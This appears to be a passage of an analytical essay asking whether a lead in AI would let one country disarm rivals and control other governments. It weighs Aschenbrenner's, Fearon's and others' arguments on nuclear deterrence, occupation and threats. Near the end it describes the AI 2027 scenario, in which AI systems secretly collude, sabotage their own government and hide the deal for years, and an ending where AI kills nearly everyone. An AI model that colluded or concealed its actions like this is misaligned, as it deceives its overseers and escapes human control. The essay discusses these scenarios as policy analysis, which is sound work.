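| Patell and Guest's definition | Get its preferred outcomes everywhere, indefinitely | Potentially all five |

In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", in which they would keep the upper hand. Democracy abroad would need local judges, police officers and losing candidates who accepted its rules. The United States did not gain this kind of control from its position after 1991. In 1998, its pressure failed even to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, although denying a country a technology takes far less than spreading a political system.

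An AI or a ruler that did not care whether people survived would need much less than this. It could kill people instead of governing them, so the difficulty of making them obey would not protect them.

### Whether a lead in AI brings military dominance

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* how a small lead in AI could grow without the leader doing anything better than its rivals. A country that is one year behind stays behind by the same proportion if capabilities grow exponentially, but it falls behind by a growing proportion if the growth rate itself keeps rising, even when both countries follow the same path.

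Suppose, for example, that the leader's capability is 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of years until growth would become infinite. A rival on the same path but *l* years behind has a capability of 1/(*d* + *l*), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

1 + *l*/*d*

With a one-year lead, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as its rival when *d* is four years, twice as capable when *d* is one year, and eleven times when *d* is a tenth of a year. But nothing real grows to infinity, and the rival catches up once the leader slows down. The leader therefore has to use its temporary advantage to gain a permanent one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might do this by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

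Pimpale expects AI systems of the current kind to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent. Several projects might then advance together, with none far ahead.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. The American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI researchers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The example supports his claim about destroying armies, but Iraq's government stayed in power for another twelve years after its defeat.

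Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to disarming everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that defenders can use decoys, disconnect their command systems from outside networks, move their forces at random, or deliver weapons without missiles. He adds that the attacker gets only one attempt and cannot test its plan under real conditions.

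A rough calculation shows how reliable such an attack would have to be. Suppose a country has 200 single-missile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If missile defences also stop 95 percent of the missiles that survive, the chance that none gets through rises to about 90 percent. The attacker still has about one chance in ten of losing a city. This calculation treats failures as independent, but in a real attack one mistaken assumption by the attacker could save many launchers at once.

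A superintelligent AI might find a method that no human has thought of. Fearon replies that if writers can assume any ability the laws of physics allow, there is no limit to the threats they can imagine and no sensible way to choose a policy. This is a fair criticism of the debate, but it doesn't show that such a method is impossible.

### Stopping other countries' AI

Under Pimpale's definition, the leader could leave other countries' governments alone, provided it could stop their most advanced AI work. Stopping that work may be feasible while it requires large data centres. Pimpale notes that current projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and bombing.

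Denying others the technology would probably get harder over time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that better algorithms would allow more of the world's existing computers to run dangerous AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise expect that widely available hardware would eventually be enough to develop superintelligence. The leader would then have to watch ordinary offices and laboratories in every country, find people who broke the rules, and punish them. It would need people to obey, and so would need the same local knowledge and local police that political control requires.

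The leader could avoid some of this by staying so far ahead that weaker AI systems posed no threat to it. Pimpale's definition allows for that, because it requires only that rivals not have stronger technology. But a weaker system might still help someone make a biological weapon, and to prevent that, the leader would have to monitor far more people.

### What the critics dispute

Few critics of these arguments focus on the step from military dominance to political control. Those who do often start with Afghanistan. They argue that a technological lead seldom settles the outcome of a war because most wars are limited, with each side committing only part of its resources to a specific political aim. They are criticizing what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They concede that the United States would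 probably have won a total war in Afghanistan. But winning would have meant destroying the Taliban, and Afghans might still have refused to obey the government that the Americans installed.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could provide a decisive military advantage. It says this would happen only if AI brought a very rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. Rivals who expected this would have reason to attack first, and such a rapid leap would make the AI harder to control. The few people in charge of a successful project could also seize power in their own country. The paper assumes that overwhelming force would let these people take over a state, but does not examine how they would govern it afterwards.

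Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, leave open whether superintelligence would bring dominance. They worry mainly that a country might lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI, but they briefly question whether dominance would lead to political control. They read Aschenbrenner as assuming that the United States could either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. They think this "could be a tall order", but give no evidence from past occupations. By Quinlivan's ratio, occupying a country of 1.4 billion people would take 28 million soldiers and police, roughly twenty times the number of active American troops.

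### Will, bargaining and threats

Defenders of the argument can reply that strong states failed in the past because they were not ruthless enough. There is some support for this in Germany's extraction of a great deal from occupied France and China's success in obtaining outward compliance in Xinjiang. Yet the Soviet Union was far more brutal in Afghanistan than the United States was, and it failed too. In RAND's count of insurgencies, governments that relied on escalating repression and collective punishment usually lost. Ruthlessness seems to work best where nobody can protect the people who resist.

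If one power had disarmed the whole world, no foreign state could arm rebels or give them refuge. In Lyall and Wilson's analysis, such support hurt governments more than any other factor. Local officials would also see no rival likely to take over, whereas Afghan officers in 2021 could see the Taliban advancing. These differences are a good reason to doubt that past failures would be repeated.

The United States would be at a disadvantage in scale, because it has about one person for every 23 people elsewhere, while China has more than 100 people for every Uyghur. It would need either a great many capable machines or a great many local intermediaries. It would also have to prevent a later American government from deciding to stop, since that would end its control without a defeat abroad.

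Another reply is that a superhuman strategist would also be a superhuman negotiator. Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors treats conquest largely as diplomacy, and nearly every lasting empire depended on bargains with local groups. An AI could work out which faction feared which neighbour and offer each faction the least it would accept.

But a bargain also depends on whether people believe the stronger side will keep its word, and overwhelming power makes its promises harder to believe. Patell and Guest describe two problems. A promise is credible if the leader would lose more than it gained by breaking it, but a leader that could take whatever it wanted might gain enormously. Its intentions could also change, because new people may come to office and the same people may want more once they can get it. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would face both problems.

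Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could also let countries make binding commitments. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would leave the leader barely able to threaten another country's survival. A leader that took such steps would make its promises more believable by giving up part of its dominance.

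The most plausible reply is that the leader might not need to occupy anyone if threats are enough. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work once revealed from those that work only while secret. A state can threaten others with the first kind, but it has to use the second kind to benefit from it. Finland's caution towards the Soviet Union and Poland's imposition of martial law in 1981 show how much a government may do when it fears a stronger neighbour.

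Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet American superiority has given Washington no noticeable ability to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. He attributes North Korea's security to its ability to retaliate. The case is therefore good evidence about dominance below the nuclear level, but it does not show how North Korea would behave towards a power that could remove its deterrent.

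Iraq in the 1990s is a better test of that, because it had no nuclear weapons. Saddam still fired on American patrols and kept weapons inspectors out for almost four years. In Venezuela, American threats have secured control over oil money and the release of prisoners, but have not yet brought an election that could remove the ruling group from power. Threats seem to work best when the stronger side can check whether the weaker one has obeyed and obeying does not endanger the weaker government's survival.

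A ban on advanced AI would only partly meet these conditions. Inspectors could check large data centres, and a government could close them and stay in office. But the government might expect the ban to leave it permanently at the leader's mercy. Patell and Guest warn that a state in this position might even risk nuclear war to stop the leader in time.

### What is supposed to follow victory

Forecasts are usually vague about what happens after the leader has won. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a scenario in which the American government races to develop superintelligence and gain control over AI worldwide. They oppose this plan, but suggest the leader might win others over by demonstrating its capabilities and guaranteeing them a share of the benefits, or by propaganda and manipulation. Beyond that, they mostly list open questions, such as how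 the global order would change, how to avoid permanent authoritarian rule, and how little the leader could intervene in other countries and still keep the world stable. They say a successful project could leave the last question to future superintelligent AI. They also recognise that the measures needed to make the world safe might be too invasive to be politically possible.

Amadori and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether a state that won the race would remain stable internally. According to Patell and Guest, rivals might expect to catch up, in which case they would need to trust the leader's restraint for only a limited time. They would also have less reason to keep obeying the leader.

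*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is unusually specific about what happens next. In one of its two endings, AI with goals of its own kills nearly everyone, leaving almost no one to govern. In the other, the leading American AI makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. When protests break out in China around 2030, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A coup and elections follow, and countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls.

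This story avoids the usual difficulties of occupation because the Chinese government loses the machines it relies on, much as Eastern Europe's communist governments lost the support of their police in 1989. It assumes that China has handed so much of its security apparatus to AI that the government would fall if the AI defected, and that the two AI systems keep their bargain and conceal it for years. Even then, the new Chinese government would need courts, police, and politicians who accept losing elections.
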